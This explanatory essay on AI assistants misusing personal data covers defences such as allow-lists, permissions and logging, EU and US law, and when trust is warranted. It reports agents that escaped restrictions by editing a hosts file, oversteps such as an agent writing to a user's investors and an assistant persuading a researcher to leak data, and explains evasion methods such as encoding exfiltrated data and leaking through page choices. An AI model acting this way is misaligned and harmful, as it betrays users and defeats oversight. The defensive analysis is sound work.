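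How much least privilege protects a user depends on when the model misbehaves. Suppose Ruth sets her assistant 20 tasks a day, and one in 50 needs her health notes. An assistant with standing access can read the notes during every task, whereas one given access task by task can read them only about once every two and a half days. Task-by-task access therefore removes 98% of the opportunities for a model that misbehaves at random. It would do much less against the backdoor that Zhang and Pei aimed at carers, because questions about medicine activate it, and those are the tasks for which an assistant needs health information.

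An assistant with limited access misses things, such as the need to check Ruth's metformin, or has to ask her first. People tire of such questions, and some respond as Matt Robb did, with "always allow" settings. Permissions that the software works out from the task are therefore more valuable than those the user has to approve each time.

### Outbound limits and the duty of security

Outbound limits control where a system can send data, usually through an allow-list of approved destinations. If the model outputs a request to any other address, the software refuses it. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that hosted services with strict allow-lists are less exposed to their attack, but think such lists are not typical of the systems that people run for themselves.

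Their attack also shows why scanning the content of outgoing requests is a weaker defence than an allow-list, which does not depend on understanding the message. Before sending the stolen details, the model writes them in Base64url, a standard encoding for web addresses, in which "Ruth" becomes "UnV0aA". A filter that searches for her name would miss this. A better filter could decode it, but the attacker could train the model to use a less common encoding.

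Allow-lists fail if an approved destination accepts data from anyone. The attack on Superhuman, for example, sent emails to a Google Form. An agent may also find a way around the list. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages on a dormant German wiki while doing timed research tasks. They used it to share answers and ways to escape their restrictions. One method was to edit the file in which a computer looks up addresses, so that blocked requests appeared to go to a legitimate Microsoft address. The software that enforces an allow-list should therefore run on a machine that the agent can't alter.

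Simple mistakes can also remove limits on a model's access. Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, recounts that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet.

A strict allow-list cuts the assistant off from the open web. One compromise is to let the model open any page that a search returns, but never an address it has composed itself, so that it can't add Ruth's notes to the end of an address. The model could still leak information through its choice of pages. If an attacker owns eight of the pages in the results, he learns 3 bits of information (log₂ 8) from which of them the model opens. Singling out one of 1,000 diagnoses takes about 10 bits, so four such choices would be enough. This is slower and more conspicuous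 than sending the notes directly. The search company also still receives the search query.

#### Separating reading from sending

A deployer can also keep private data and outgoing channels apart. Zhang and Pei point out that common agent packages bundle memory and web search, the combination their attack requires. A wrapper could turn off the web and messaging tools as soon as health notes enter the model's input, and turn them back on only if the user approves the exact text to be sent.

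In February 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which advises controllers and processors. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the advice includes a "rule of 2", under which an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action all at once. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is similar but covers only actions that send data out. The AEPD's rule would also cover other automatic actions, such as an assistant cancelling a user's meeting with her lawyer.

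Ruth's request about her scan involves all three elements: the clinic's email, her health notes and a message to Hanna. Under the rule, the assistant would need her approval only to send the message, which adds one tap. But if an assistant works through a busy inbox all day, the approvals would add up to much of the work it was supposed to save, and a user who approves 100 messages a day will not read them carefully.

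The legal basis for all these measures is Article 32, which requires controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, including the risk of unauthorised disclosure, and to test their measures regularly. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text for data protection officers, adds that the duty applies both when an organisation designs a system and while it uses it. A deployer that adds web access to an assistant with memory has changed the risk and should reassess its security.

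### Checks on a model's origin

A publisher can release a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if even one weight changes. A deployer can compare this with the hash of its own copy to detect tampering after publication and fake copies from impostors. The comparison cannot show what the publisher put into the weights. To assess that, the deployer needs to know who trained and fine-tuned the model and on what data. Backdoor scanners can add only imperfect evidence.

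The GDPR gives the deployer of a hosted model some leverage. Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees". The contract must limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions, require it to delete or return the data afterwards and let the controller audit it. A processor needs the controller's permission to hire another processor, and remains fully liable to the controller if that processor fails to meet its data protection duties.

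Article 28 does not cover the publisher of downloaded weights, because the publisher processes no data on the deployer's behalf. The clinic must still choose its model carefully to meet its general duties under Articles 24, 25 and 32, but those articles give it no right to inspect the publisher's training data. If the clinic switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one, it no longer involves a hosting company that could misuse patients' records, but it also loses the contract that bound that company.

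The roles can also be hard to tell apart. Iglesias reports in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the Spanish guidance calls for specific analysis when an agent uses outside services or is itself another company's service. The controller has to design and document the data flows between them.

Strict checks on a model's origin limit which models a deployer can use. A specialist assistant for carers might be available only from an unknown fine-tuner, as in Zhang and Pei's scenario, so a cautious deployer would have to use a more general model. Rescorla considers it critical that trusted providers offer both hosted and open-weight models.

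### Logging and breach notification

A useful log records every tool call in full, including the destination and content, and is stored where the model can't edit it. It can help investigators stop further thefts and establish what data was taken and from whom, though it does not prevent the first theft.

Logging conflicts with data minimisation, because a full log copies the data the deployer is trying to protect. A full log of Ruth's one request would contain everything the model read about her. According to Letslaw, the measures in the Spanish guidance include limits on logs and memory. A deployer could delete the contents of requests after a few weeks and keep their destinations and sizes for a long time, but a theft discovered after the deletion would be harder to reconstruct.

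The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Articles 33 and 34 set out what must follow:

1. A processor that discovers a breach tells the controller without undue delay.
2. The controller notifies the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice describes what happened, the likely consequences and the response, and where possible gives the approximate number of people and records affected.
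3. If the risk to people is high, the controller also tells them without undue delay and in plain language.

The controller must document every breach, including those it does not have to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high.

One fault can lead to many breach notifications. The AEPD's *Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026), which covers breaches notified to the agency in March 2026, highlights that an incident at a single processor can cause breaches at many controllers. A hosted model may serve thousands of deployers, and after an incident each would have to work out what its own copy of the assistant had disclosed.

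The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the controller becomes aware of it, so a deployer that keeps no logs may never have to report anything. It would probably be violating its duties to test its security and demonstrate compliance, but its users would still not be told about the breach.

Article 34 waives the duty to notify individuals if the stolen data was unintelligible to outsiders, for example because it was encrypted. This exemption is less likely to apply when a model leaks the data, because a model has to read data in decrypted form and can send it out that way. The article also allows a public announcement instead when contacting individuals would take disproportionate effort. This could matter in cases like OpenAI's 53 image leaks, since the company says it can't link the images to accounts.

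#### The breach notified in Spain

On 14 September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent used a well-known language model. It first looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for vulnerabilities on its own and found one that let it alter personal data and open invoices.

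According to the AEPD, an outsider appears to have used the agent as a tool to link the stages of an attack. Markovic describes the breach less specifically, as one blamed on an agent "acting on its own". The agent planned some of the steps itself, but a person seems to have chosen the target. The organisation had not given the agent access to its data, so the case differs from one in which an assistant acts against its users. The AEPD adds that neither the model nor its provider's systems were necessarily compromised.

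All of this comes from the affected organisation's own notification, which the AEPD had not yet analysed. The agency says one case does not establish a trend, but considers it a significant sign that such attacks are no longer theoretical. Markovic quotes its deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, advising organisations to minimise data, limit access, fix vulnerabilities and control suppliers. Those measures would also limit what a malicious assistant could do from inside an organisation.

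### What running a model locally fixes

When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the model provider doesn't receive their conversations, so it has none to hand over to a court. The provider also can't replace the model overnight.

The weights stay the same, however, so a backdoor still works, and Rescorla calls local models only "somewhat safer" for this reason. Hidden instructions in emails also still work. The danger comes mostly from the tools. On a machine with no network connection, a malicious model cannot send data to its maker, but Ruth's assistant could not search the web or write to Hanna either.

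Local models are also less capable. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best hosted ones in early December. The gap is wider for most home users, whose laptops can run only much smaller models. The user also takes over the provider's work of installing security updates and watching for attacks.

### What attestation proves

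Attestation is technical proof of which software is running on a remote machine. It could give users of a hosted model some of the assurance that they would get from running it themselves. It usually works as follows:

1. The server has a processor with a protected area, which the server's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The manufacturer has built a secret signing key into the chip.
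2. When the software starts, the chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this hash and sends it to the user's device.
4. The device checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved versions.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the user's data so that only that protected area can decrypt it.

If Ruth's assistant ran this way, she could confirm that the server was running software that outside experts had examined, such as a version that keeps no logs. If the hash also covered the weights and the standing instructions, the provider could not secretly give her a different model from the one everyone else uses.

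But the hash only identifies the weights, so a model with a backdoor also has a valid hash. Suppose a provider trained its model to copy out a journalist's sources whenever her name appeared in the input. Every user's device would confirm the same weights, but only the journalist would be harmed. Attestation also doesn't cover material that arrives later, such as emails and web pages.

It has other drawbacks. The provider has to publish enough of its software for outsiders to examine, and the outsiders have to examine it again after every update. Users must trust the chip's manufacturer, and anyone who extracted a signing key could forge the proof.

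### The limits compared

The table rates each limit by whether it stops personal data from reaching an outsider, assuming the deployer has set it up correctly. "Data-recording weights" are model weights that Feng and Tramèr prepared so that fine-tuning would write records into the model.

| Limit | Altered weights | Data-recording weights | Hostile chatbot | Hijacking | The model's own ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
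| Least privilege | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Reduces | Reduces |
| Outbound allow-list | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces | Reduces |
| Separating reading from sending | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Blocks | Reduces |
| Origin checks | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched |
| Logging | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces | Reduces |
| Running locally, with network tools | Untouched | Reduces | Blocks | Untouched | Untouched |
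| Running locally, with no network | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Reduces |
| Attestation | Reduces | Untouched | Reduces | Untouched | Untouched |

Several limits don't protect people from a hostile chatbot, because users type their details straight to the operator who wants them. Running a model locally blocks this route, since the operator never receives what users type. Origin checks help if a chatbot store verifies its publishers and reads their system prompts. Attestation helps only if the hash covers the system prompt and somebody has read that prompt.

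Separation blocks hijacking only in its strictest form, where the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. This design is weaker against altered weights, because a malicious planning model could write a harmful plan before any email arrives.

Weights designed to record their fine-tuning data get past the allow-list and the log because the records leave inside the finished model or its answers, not in a tool call. Least privilege helps if the clinic leaves unnecessary records out of the fine-tuning data. The attacker must also obtain the weights or query the model to get the records, and he can do neither if the clinic runs the model locally and only for its own staff.

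Even a model with no network access could pursue its own ends by persuading a person to pass information on, as Atlas did with the junior researcher Jenny. Logging reduces the risk only because someone who reads the log can prevent it from happening again.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems and models as products. The AI Act's amended scope includes providers, wherever they are established, that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

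Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals most directly with tampered models. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 25(4) partly fills the GDPR's gap on suppliers by requiring providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with companies that supply components. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models.

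The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
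- From 2 August 2028, they apply to systems that are part of regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool that was put on the market in November 2027 and never met Article 15. A general assistant like Ruth's would usually not count as high-risk, even with access to her health notes, because the classification depends mainly on the system's intended use.

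Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its infrastructure and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The protection requirement makes it harder for an outsider to alter a leading company's weights, but it would not cover someone who fine-tunes a small open-weight model and republishes it with a backdoor. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that manipulates users into revealing their hobbies would probably not meet that threshold.

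### Consumer law in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, such as a false promise that a chatbot keeps health information private. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

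The unfairness test suits malicious models better than a law about leaks would, because it doesn't require that data left the system or that the company meant harm. Ruth also could hardly have avoided the injury, since she can't inspect the model's weights. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and consumers can't sue under it. They depend on state laws, some of which let them sue.

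The FTC is now using these powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly requested documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. These demands for evidence don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law.

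All 50 states require companies to notify people of certain data breaches. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule adds a federal notification duty for apps that hold personal health records and fall outside the medical privacy law. Under the rule, an unauthorised disclosure by the company is a breach, so the rule might cover an assistant that sent Ruth's notes to her employer. It is less clear whether a general assistant counts as a health record under the rule.

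### Gaps in the law

The duty to notify people applies only after a data breach, and a model can harm its user without one. If Ruth's assistant threatens her or slants its advice about her settlement, nobody unauthorised has seen her data. The company has probably still infringed the GDPR, which requires fair processing and forbids uses incompatible with the original purpose, and she could claim compensation. But she would recognise only the threat, and if the company found the slanted advice in its logs, the breach rules would probably not require it to tell her.

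Fault is also difficult to establish. When Ruth's employer receives her notes, the cause may be a backdoor, a hidden instruction or a tendency in the model that nobody intended. The GDPR reduces what she has to prove by requiring the controller to show that it was not responsible, and she can claim the full amount from any responsible controller or processor. A company that has paid can then use the GDPR to recover a share from the others, but not from the publisher of downloaded weights, who is neither a controller nor a processor.

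The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help because it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not the loss of privacy itself. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include many of the models that people download.

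No settled standard exists for disclosing a model's misconduct. OpenAI's agents made their first successful post on the German wiki on 24 May 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network, who browsed like people, first appeared on 21 June, and that the posting stopped the next day. OpenAI first acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode on 5 September, the day after outside researchers published their findings. By contrast, it had disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face after one day.

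The company said it had treated the break-in as a security incident and the wiki posts as a research matter, which it normally describes in publications about its models. It acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. That framework would bind only the company itself, and only for as long as the company chose to keep it.

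Existing laws cover parts of the problem. Incident reports under the AI Act go to the authorities, not the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines these in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk. The GDPR is stricter about personal data. If an agent posts a European user's photograph online, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach applies whether the company classifies the event as a security or a research matter.

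Near misses fall outside all of these rules. Suppose a clinic's allow-list stops its assistant from sending a patient's record to an unknown server. No data has left, so there is no breach to report. The clinic can fix its own system and tell no one, even though other clinics may be running the same weights without an allow-list.

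## When trust in a deployed system is warranted

Whatever limits her assistant has, Ruth still has to decide whether to let it read her health notes. Whether she would be right to trust it depends on the assistant, the company behind it and the evidence about both, not on how much she trusts it. People sometimes trust systems they shouldn't, as volunteers did with a sympathetic chatbot that researchers had instructed to collect their personal details.

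### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust* argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them. To trust someone is to rely on their good will, but people can also rely on others' habits, fear or greed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A shopper who no longer trusts the local shop after a poisoning may still buy food there, relying on the owner's wish to protect his profits.

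Baier describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something she values. Ruth, for example, might trust an assistant with her calendar but not with her health notes. The trusted person gets some discretion over how to look after the thing, and can abuse that discretion even with good intentions, as a babysitter does if she decides to paint the nursery purple. Someone who confides in a friend trusts the friend to know about her affairs, not to manage them. The agent that wrote to Marcus's investors managed affairs that he had trusted it only to know about.

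*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It distinguishes this willingness from trustworthiness, which it divides into ability, benevolence and integrity. Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a mentor may know the profession well and be honest, but have no particular attachment to the employee who wants to confess a mistake.

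| Quality | Meaning | Evidence Ruth might have about her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skill in the relevant area | Plenty: test scores, and months of correct answers |
| Benevolence | Wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit | Little: a malicious assistant would also be helpful most of the time |
| Integrity | Keeping to principles that this person accepts | Some: the company's published rules and its record of following them |

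The last two qualities are awkward to apply to a model because they seem to require a mind. But Ruth can ask whether the model's behaviour consistently serves her interests, and whether the company keeps its promises, without deciding whether the model has a mind.

Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a manager who always punishes whoever brings bad news. His staff keep quiet because they can predict what he will do. A model that leaks data every time it meets a trigger is likewise predictable to the attacker.

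People can also cooperate without trust. An employee may work happily with a colleague she distrusts if a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Similarly, if software stops an AI assistant from sending a user's notes anywhere, the user can work with the assistant without having to trust it not to send them.

### Trusted components

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's protections, and "trustworthy" if it won't fail. Once Ruth connects her health notes and messages to the model, it is a trusted component, even if she is deeply suspicious of it. Engineers therefore try to have as few trusted components as possible, even though more trust sounds like a good thing in ordinary speech.

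In a draft textbook chapter, Schneider (2007) says a trustworthy system should do everything users expect and nothing they don't, despite attacks and mistakes, and there should be a compelling basis for believing that it does. By that standard, even a harmless model is not trustworthy until someone has good evidence that it is harmless.

Reading a program's code may not show that trust in it is warranted. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a back door that leaves no trace in the code people read. It uses a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into a binary that a computer can run.

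1. Thompson changed a compiler so that, whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, the result also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added another change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He translated this version, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source code.

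Both programs now had clean source code, but the official compiler still put the back door into every new compiler and login program it built. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they have no reason to trust, and that trusting the people who wrote it may matter more.

This advice is harder to follow with AI, because even an honest model provider may know less about its model than a programmer knows about her own code. Trust in the provider's staff is a reason to think that they did not plant a backdoor, but a much weaker reason to think that no outsider poisoned the training data or that the model has no unintended harmful tendency.

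### What users believe and do

Many Americans use AI without trusting it. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 63% had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% did both. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center. They found that 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expected it to become more secure. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, yet about half used chatbots.

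Surveys of chatbot users give more detail, though from smaller and less representative samples. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, in *From Awareness to Practice*, recruited 267 American users through social media and personal contacts. Most were under 35, and most had a degree. When asked whether they were confident that chatbots handled their data securely and responsibly, they answered 1.98 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. About 61% were uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot, but only 41% were likely to review their privacy settings after using one.

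Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, in *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), asked 211 British users which of eight protective steps they had ever taken. The average was 1.4. About 31% had deleted their chat history and 27% had removed sensitive details from a prompt, but only 15 people (7%) had opted out of having their chats used for training. Most did not know that they could. Of the 61 who did know, three quarters had not opted out. (The paper gives this as 41 of 61, but the number must be 46 if 15 had opted out.)

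More than a third also misunderstood the controls, thinking that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their chats. A user who shares a secret believing she can later withdraw it from the model is relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

Malki and colleagues surveyed people about ten scenarios, including one in which a malicious chatbot manipulates someone into sharing bank details. Only 21% had previously considered this scenario, and 64% thought it possible. Once it had been described to them, a third were very concerned, the highest share for any of the ten.

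#### Whether concern changes what people disclose

Concern seems to affect which details people share with a chatbot more than whether they use one. *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 users and non-users. Users rarely shared identifiers or passwords but often shared information about their health, lifestyle, living standards and opinions.

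People may also be less reluctant to share health data when they have a reason to share it. In Gumusel and colleagues' survey, 70% of participants chose medical information when asked in general which kinds of data they would hesitate to share. Malki and colleagues told their participants to assume that the information was relevant to their task, and only 21% were completely unwilling to share their medical history. The two groups lived in different countries and answered different questions, so the wording explains at most part of the gap. But a real user with a rash has a task, as Malki and colleagues' participants did.

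These surveys can't establish whether concern causes people to disclose less, because they rely on what people remember or predict about themselves and didn't measure actual disclosures. Zufferey and colleagues found that users were less concerned than non-users. Worried people may avoid chatbots, or people may worry less once they are used to them. Most non-users, however, said they didn't use chatbots because they had no need or opportunity. Half of the users said they would give up chatbots for privacy reasons, such as a leak, but they might not do so in practice.

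Stated views about AI can also change within an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that reading a few articles about the dangers of AI substantially changed people's answers, although the study's questions were not about privacy. To settle whether concern about privacy affects what people type, researchers would need to change that concern in an experiment and then count what participants typed.

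A lack of precautions does not necessarily mean that people trust a system, either. Some of Malki and colleagues' participants were cynical about privacy or overwhelmed by the technology. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these people cooperate without trust, because they see no good alternative.

Withholding sensitive details from a chat offers less protection when an AI agent can read the user's accounts. In the British survey, 93% of respondents were completely unwilling to share banking details with a chatbot. But someone who would never type her account number may give an agent access to an inbox that contains it, making one decision about access instead of hundreds about what to reveal.

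### An argument against trust

The evidence about malicious models suggests an argument in five steps:

1. Users and deployers cannot establish in advance that a model is not malicious.
2. A model with personal data and a way to act or advise can do serious harm.
3. Trust is warranted only by good evidence of conduct or by firm bounds on the damage.
4. Many deployments offer neither.
5. So trust in those deployments is not warranted.

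*Ruling out malice.* A deployer can make malice less probable but can't prove that a model is harmless, because scanners miss some backdoors and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Suppose that 1% of the specialist models on a platform steal data, and that a scanner catches 88% of them without false alarms. A model that passes the scan then has about a 0.12% chance of being one that steals data. If the scanner catches only 20% of them, which is possible because nobody has tested it on such models, the chance is about 0.8%. The opening premise is therefore correct if it means that harmlessness can't be proved, but too strong if it means that checking achieves nothing. People who use a hosted model can't scan it.

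The best-supported premise is that a malicious model could do serious harm, provided that it has access to personal information or tools. A recipe assistant without memory or tools has too little information to do much damage. An assistant that can't send anything out can still ruin Ruth's employment claim by giving her bad advice.

The premise that either evidence or bounds can warrant trust is the most open to dispute. One problem is that bounds make trust unnecessary rather than warranted. The argument works better if it is about reliance, which either evidence or bounds can justify.

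The premise is also stricter than Baier's view. She thinks trust can be reasonable if there are no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference, as when people trust strangers in a library. Ruth has no particular reason to suspect her assistant, so by this standard she may trust it and the argument fails.

Baier's standard suits the library because a dangerous stranger will often look or act suspicious. A well-hidden backdoor shows no such signs. If Ruth would notice nothing unusual whether or not her assistant had one, then noticing nothing gives her little reason to trust it. Her lack of suspicion supports trust only to the extent that she, or someone who would warn her, could have noticed a backdoor.

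How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of giving a task to the assistant, *L* the loss if it misuses the data, and *p* the chance that it does. The task is worth the risk if *B* is greater than *pL*, or in other words if:

*p* < *B* / *L*

Suppose the assistant saves Ruth $5 worth of time, and a leak of her psychiatric history would cost her the equivalent of $50,000. She should use it only if the chance of misuse is below one in 10,000. If narrower permissions reduce the worst loss to $500, that threshold rises to one in 100. Evidence that misuse is unlikely and limits on the harm it could do can therefore substitute for each other, and a deployment that is moderately good at both may be acceptable.

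This calculation is unfair to Ruth's sister Hanna. She bears part of the loss if her messages leak but gets none of the benefit, so she might refuse a risk that is worthwhile for Ruth.

Many deployed systems offer neither strict limits nor evidence that outsiders can examine. This is clearly true of a specialist model from an unknown publisher with access to both memory and the web, and of a store chatbot whose instructions nobody has checked. It may not be true of most systems, because it is unclear what share of deployed assistants have strict limits. The large hosted assistants fall somewhere in between, as their providers publish test results and have a record that outsiders can examine.

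The conclusion is about whether there are grounds for trusting these models, and does not imply that any of them is malicious. Giving house keys to a stranger is an unwarranted risk even if he only waters the plants.

### Objections to the argument

#### Ordinary software cannot be fully inspected either

Rescorla himself points out that companies keep the source code of much software secret and that even published code is very hard to verify. If this made it unwarranted to rely on a system, Ruth would also have to stop using her email program.

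One answer is that software offers more to check than a model does. A reader's note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture cites a countermeasure from the reader's own PhD dissertation, called diverse double-compiling. This method compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary should match its binary exactly. This works because the source code is a separate description of what the binary should do. Nobody has written such a description of a model's weights, and retraining a model normally produces different weights.

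Ordinary software is also more predictable than an AI model. It follows rules that programmers wrote, so in normal use it mostly does what it did before. Rescorla notes that a model can respond unexpectedly even to an input very similar to those in its training data. An email program has little discretion over what to do with a message, whereas Ruth's assistant can search for it, summarise it, answer it or act on it.

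These are differences of degree. A secretive email program from an unknown company, with full access to Ruth's inbox, would fail the same test that a malicious assistant might fail, so the argument has to apply to such software too.

#### Providers have reputations and legal exposure

A provider that stole from its users could lose customers and face lawsuits. This gives users a good reason to rely on it, just as Baier's shopper relies on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. But the threat deters theft only if the chance of exposure is high enough. A company that could gain $10 million from misusing personal data, but would lose $1 billion if caught, has a financial reason not to misuse it if the chance of exposure is above 1%. The chance is probably much higher than that for selling conversations, which would involve employees, buyers and contracts, but slightly slanted advice in a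 few conversations might never be discovered.

Reputation also does not deter an outsider who poisons the training data or an anonymous publisher who can return under another name. It only gives an established provider a reason to look for tampering.

Baier proposes that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that one party relies on a quality in the other, such as ignorance or fear, that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. A provider passes this test if it would be happy for every user to understand its data settings, and fails if its business depends on users not finding the opt-out. The British survey shows that most users did not know about the opt-out, but it does not show that any provider depended on their ignorance.

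The argument should therefore include a provider's reputation as evidence of its conduct. It then no longer applies to some ordinary uses of well-known assistants, especially those that involve little sensitive data.

#### Confirmed cases are few

The scarcity of known victims may be some evidence that malicious models are uncommon, but its strength depends on how often thefts come to light. If each theft has a 1% chance of being confirmed, there is about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that none of 300 thefts would have been confirmed. If the chance is 0.1%, the same is true of about 3,000 thefts.

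Someone who asks a popular chatbot an ordinary question probably runs a very small risk. Even 3,000 victims would be one in 400,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

But the track record is less useful for judging agents. Assistants such as Muse are only months old, and years of experience with chatbots that could only answer questions are little help in assessing them. A lack of past incidents is also less reassuring when a single altered model could harm thousands of people at once.

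#### People rightly trust doctors they cannot verify

Baier observes that people trust doctors, drivers and pilots with their safety and hardly feel reckless doing so. Few patients could judge a doctor's competence, let alone her motives, yet it would be absurd to call all patients who trust their doctors unreasonable.

However, patients have second-hand evidence of their doctor's conduct. A medical school examined her, a regulator licensed her, colleagues see her work, and a court can hear a patient's complaint. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people can use information from third parties to assess someone's integrity before they have much direct experience of that person.

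Ruth can reasonably trust her assistant without inspecting it herself if someone competent and independent has done so and she has good reason to believe this. For an AI system, the inspectors would be auditors who can examine the weights, standing instructions, logs and record of incidents, and who gain nothing from a favourable verdict.

She would also need to know that the audited system is the one answering her, because a provider can replace a model overnight. Attestation could help, and Rescorla mentions that Apple and Meta already use it for some of their AI services. He adds that most commercial versions can't withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a hosting company has. Apple and Meta also mainly promise that these systems won't leak private data, not that the answers are correct.

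### Where reliance is reasonable

These concessions narrow the argument's conclusion. Relying on a system is unwarranted if it could do serious harm with the data it holds, no independent party has good evidence of how it behaves, and nothing outside the model firmly limits the damage. The table applies these three conditions to five hypothetical deployments.

| Deployment | Evidence of conduct | Bounds on damage | Is reliance warranted? |
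|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist model from an unknown publisher, with memory and web access | Only its own answers | Almost none | No |
| The same model on a computer with no network | Only its own answers | Data can't leave directly | Yes for drafting letters; no for important advice |
| Major provider's chatbot, for a health question with no name or connected accounts | Reputation, published tests, wide use | Little data to misuse | Usually, if the user checks important answers |
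| Major provider's agent, with an inbox, health notes and "always allow" permissions | The same, but a short record as an agent | Few | Not for the most sensitive data |
| Clinic's scheduling assistant, with narrow permissions and an allow-list | Contract, audits and logs | Strong | Usually, for scheduling |

A company could supply both a chatbot and an agent that use the same weights. Its reputation may be a good enough reason to ask the chatbot about a rash, but not to give the agent access to ten years of email.

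### The cost of too little trust

Refusing to rely on AI also has drawbacks. Baier points out that nobody can look after everything she values by herself, and that the people best placed to help with something are also well placed to harm it. For example, a patient who protects her privacy by hiding her symptoms from every doctor doesn't get treated.

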